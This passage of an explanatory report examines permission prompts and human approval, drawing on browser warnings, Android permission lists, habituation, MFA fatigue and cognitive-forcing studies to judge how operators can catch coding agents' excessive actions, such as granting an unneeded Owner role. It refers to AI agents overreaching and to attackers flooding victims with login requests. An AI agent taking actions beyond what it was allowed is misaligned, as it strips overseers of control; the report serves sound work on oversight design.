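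In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six different periods for storing exceptions to connection warnings, and recorded 1.6 million warnings. They also calculated a regret rate, which is the share of repeat warnings that people heeded after they had ignored the first warning and the exception had expired.

| How long Chrome remembered an exception | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
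|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Some of the rise in the middle column is just arithmetic, as in the example of the two sites, because longer storage removes repeat warnings that people had already decided to ignore. The experiment therefore can't show that people read the remaining warnings more carefully, although Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer false alarms will have that effect over time.

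The regret rate is more relevant to standing permissions. When Chrome asked again after a month or more, people reversed about a quarter of their decisions. A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake, because some people may have been distracted the second time or had less need to visit the site. Google chose one week as a compromise.

If developers would also reverse a quarter of their "don't ask again" choices in Claude Code on a second look, making those choices expire would reveal many unwanted permissions and add only an occasional prompt. The administrator in the billing example might not renew a colleague's Owner role after a month, particularly if the prompt listed which of the role's powers the colleague had used. This idea comes from browser data, and nobody appears to have tested it with AI agents.

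### Attention to Android's permission list

In 2011, when Felt, Ha and colleagues collected the data for *Android Permissions* (2012), Android showed users a list of everything an app would be able to do before they installed it. They could either accept the whole list or cancel. Unlike browser warnings, the list did not fill the screen or include advice not to continue.

In a survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install apps on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and the other ten had never noticed it.

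Most users would not have understood Android's permission warnings even if they had read them. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it let the app place calls. A vivid label can therefore mislead people about what they are granting.

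The list did help a minority. Five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe in detail a time they had canceled an installation because of permissions. Three others said they used to read the list but had stopped. At the time, about 90% of apps asked for some permission, so the page usually appeared whether or not the app was safe.

An app's permission request resembles a coding agent's because the user has already chosen the app and wants it to work, just as a developer wants the agent to finish its task. But an app's list of permissions was fixed at installation, whereas an agent's requests depend on what it decides to do next.

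### Habituation and warnings that change their appearance

People start paying less attention to a warning almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure how strongly people's visual processing areas responded to security warnings. The response dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling. The researchers then designed a warning that changed its appearance, and people's responses to it declined less.

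Brain scans measure attention, but members of the same group later measured decisions about permissions in a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank apps from an app store the researchers had built. Before the students started, the researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time, and tested whether they knew the list.

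The students saw about five permission requests per weekday. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with risky permissions. After three weeks, students whose requests always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose requests changed in colour, layout or animation rejected 76%.

This is probably the closest of the older experiments to permission-expanding advice, because the students decided on access to their own phones and the researchers had planted the bad requests. Discouragingly, the catch rate fell sharply with only five requests a day, far fewer than many developers face. Habituation may not fully explain the drop, since students who installed a risky app also saw that nothing bad happened, as is usual when someone grants an unneeded Owner role.

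Changing how prompts look takes little work and doesn't slow the user down. But these students knew which permissions to reject, so the new design only had to get them to read the prompt. It would do little for an administrator who reads the prompt but doesn't know that an Owner can delete servers. The experiment also used apps instead of AI agents, and a comparable test with a coding agent's prompts is hard to find.

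### Login approvals and number matching

Many office workers regularly have to approve a sign-in on a phone app after entering their password. This second step, called multi-factor authentication, should stop a thief who has only the password. But the thief can enter the password repeatedly, and each attempt sends another request to the victim's phone.

*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how attackers get victims to approve login requests. They send hundreds of requests in a short time, until the annoyed victim presses "accept" by accident or to make them stop. Accepting gives the attacker access to the account, although no AI system has recommended it.

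Attackers don't always need to wear people down. According to Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Microsoft's studies found that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. A 99% catch rate would be excellent for most of the prompts in this field, but attackers can choose how many people to ask. If an attacker has 300 stolen passwords and sends one request to each owner, the chance that at least one accepts is

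1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Number matching makes such accidental approvals much harder. The sign-in screen displays a number that the user has to type into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the sign-in can't see that screen, so they don't know what to type. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023) explains that each request also has a new number, so sending more requests does little to help an attacker. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported that Microsoft was making the method standard in its app.

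Microsoft's 1% figure covers simple approvals. There seems to be no published comparison of acceptance rates before and after the change to number matching, so it is hard to tell how many fraudulent sign-ins the change has prevented. The case for number matching therefore rests mainly on how it works. It blocks an absent-minded tap, but an attacker could still phone the victim, pose as technical support and read out the number.

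The extra step also causes some failures. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* (2026) cites university records in which more than one in 20 authentication attempts failed. That figure covers multi-factor authentication in general, so it doesn't show how many failures number matching adds. Other researchers followed users through a change in a mobile login procedure and found that failed logins rose significantly and that people stayed away longer after a failure.

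Number matching works because a user who is logging in can see the number on their login screen, but the victim of an attack can't. With a coding agent, the developer started the session, so they would see the number whether the request was to run a test or to make somebody an Owner. Copying the number would prove that the developer was present, but not that the request was sensible.

An equivalent check for permissions would have to be based on the task. Before seeing the chatbot's recommendation, the administrator could choose from a list what the colleague needs to do, such as "see costs", "change payment details" or "manage servers". Software could then compare the answer with the recommended role and point out any extra permissions. Most administrators could answer without knowing Azure's roles, but the check is untested, and anyone who ticked every box to save time would defeat it.

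### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a similar idea for AI advice in general. They called their designs cognitive forcing because they were meant to make people think about a recommendation instead of just accepting it. The 199 participants had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

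The study tested three kinds of friction. Some participants made their own choice before seeing the recommendation and could then revise that choice. Others had to wait for the recommendation to appear, and others saw it only if they clicked for it. Two comparison groups saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately, and a third had no AI system.

Taken together, the cognitive forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance. Participants who used them followed fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the advice and explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from cognitive forcing.

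Here too, people's preferences would be a poor basis for choosing a design. People may also bypass a design they dislike. A developer who finds Claude Code's prompts tiresome can write a broad allow rule, whereas participants in an experiment can't turn the friction off.

Timing probably explains why the waiting design made a difference when an extra click in the browser warnings made almost none. A wait before the advice gives people time to form their own opinion, whereas the second click in a browser warning came after they had already decided. A countdown on the "Allow" button of a permission prompt would be more like the second click, because the developer would already have read the request.

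Showing advice only when people ask for it reduces overreliance partly because some people never see the advice, so they miss good recommendations as well as bad ones. This design would be a poor choice for an administrator who doesn't know Azure's roles and needs the help.

Buçinca and colleagues ran their experiment before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and direct tests of cognitive forcing on coding or security decisions with language models are hard to find. In several of the experiments described earlier, people did answer before seeing a model's advice. But in the phone-permission study at ETH Zurich, for example, everyone decided first, so we can't tell from it whether deciding first made people more resistant to the advice.

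Deciding first is not enough when people have little confidence in their own answer. The students in Osaka also gave an estimate before they saw ChatGPT's, and still moved 59% of the way towards it. An administrator who guesses at a role and then sees a chatbot's confident recommendation may behave similarly.

The 2026 tests of interrupting alerts and consequence statements, described earlier, offer more support for friction that supplies information. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, extra reading time alone doesn't explain why stating the consequence helped, because the full log took longer to read and worked no better.

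Some other safeguards in use also add a delay, but they help because people learn something during it. Peer review, which Amazon introduced after the Kiro incident, adds a second person's knowledge, and Microsoft's phased rollout lets the administrator see how a policy affects a few people before it applies to everyone. A rule that the user writes in advance takes effort but provides no new facts, which may be one reason such rules stopped so little overreach in Yan's experiment.

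### Asking about fewer, riskier actions

Friction that supplies information takes time, so people can't afford it for every request. A company could instead let routine actions run and ask only about the riskiest, such as changes to access. The share of prompts that matter is then

(number of excessive actions × share of them that the selection covers) / number of prompts.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, ten of which are excessive. If it asks for approval every time, 1% of the prompts concern an excessive action. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest actions, and these include eight of the ten excessive ones, the share rises to 16%.

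The next table applies the approval rates and median reading times from Hossain and colleagues' experiment to these two policies, each with the short description and with the screen that explained the consequence.

| What the operator sees | Excessive actions stopped (of 10) | Sound actions refused | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions, short description | 4.5 | 82 | 4.4 hours |
| All 1,000 actions, consequence explained | 7.6 | 141 | 9.2 hours |
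| The 50 riskiest, short description | 3.6 | 3 | 13 minutes |
| The 50 riskiest, consequence explained | 6.1 | 6 | 28 minutes |

With the short description, asking less often lets more excessive actions through, because two of the ten excessive actions run without a prompt and the operator is no better at judging the other eight. The benefit comes from spending some of the saved time on more detailed prompts. Operators who read 50 detailed prompts stop more excessive actions than those who read 1,000 brief ones, and they take about a tenth of the time.

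The figures for all 1,000 actions are probably too optimistic, because they are calculated as if people check the last prompt as carefully as the first, and Anthropic's testers became less careful. Fewer prompts might therefore also raise the catch rate, although screening out routine actions didn't raise it in Yan's experiment.

The policy also depends on choosing the right 50 actions. If the selection included only five of the ten excessive actions, the detailed screen would stop 3.8 of them on average, fewer than brief prompts on every action would stop. The selection must include at least six to do better, and it could easily miss roles assigned from inside a script.
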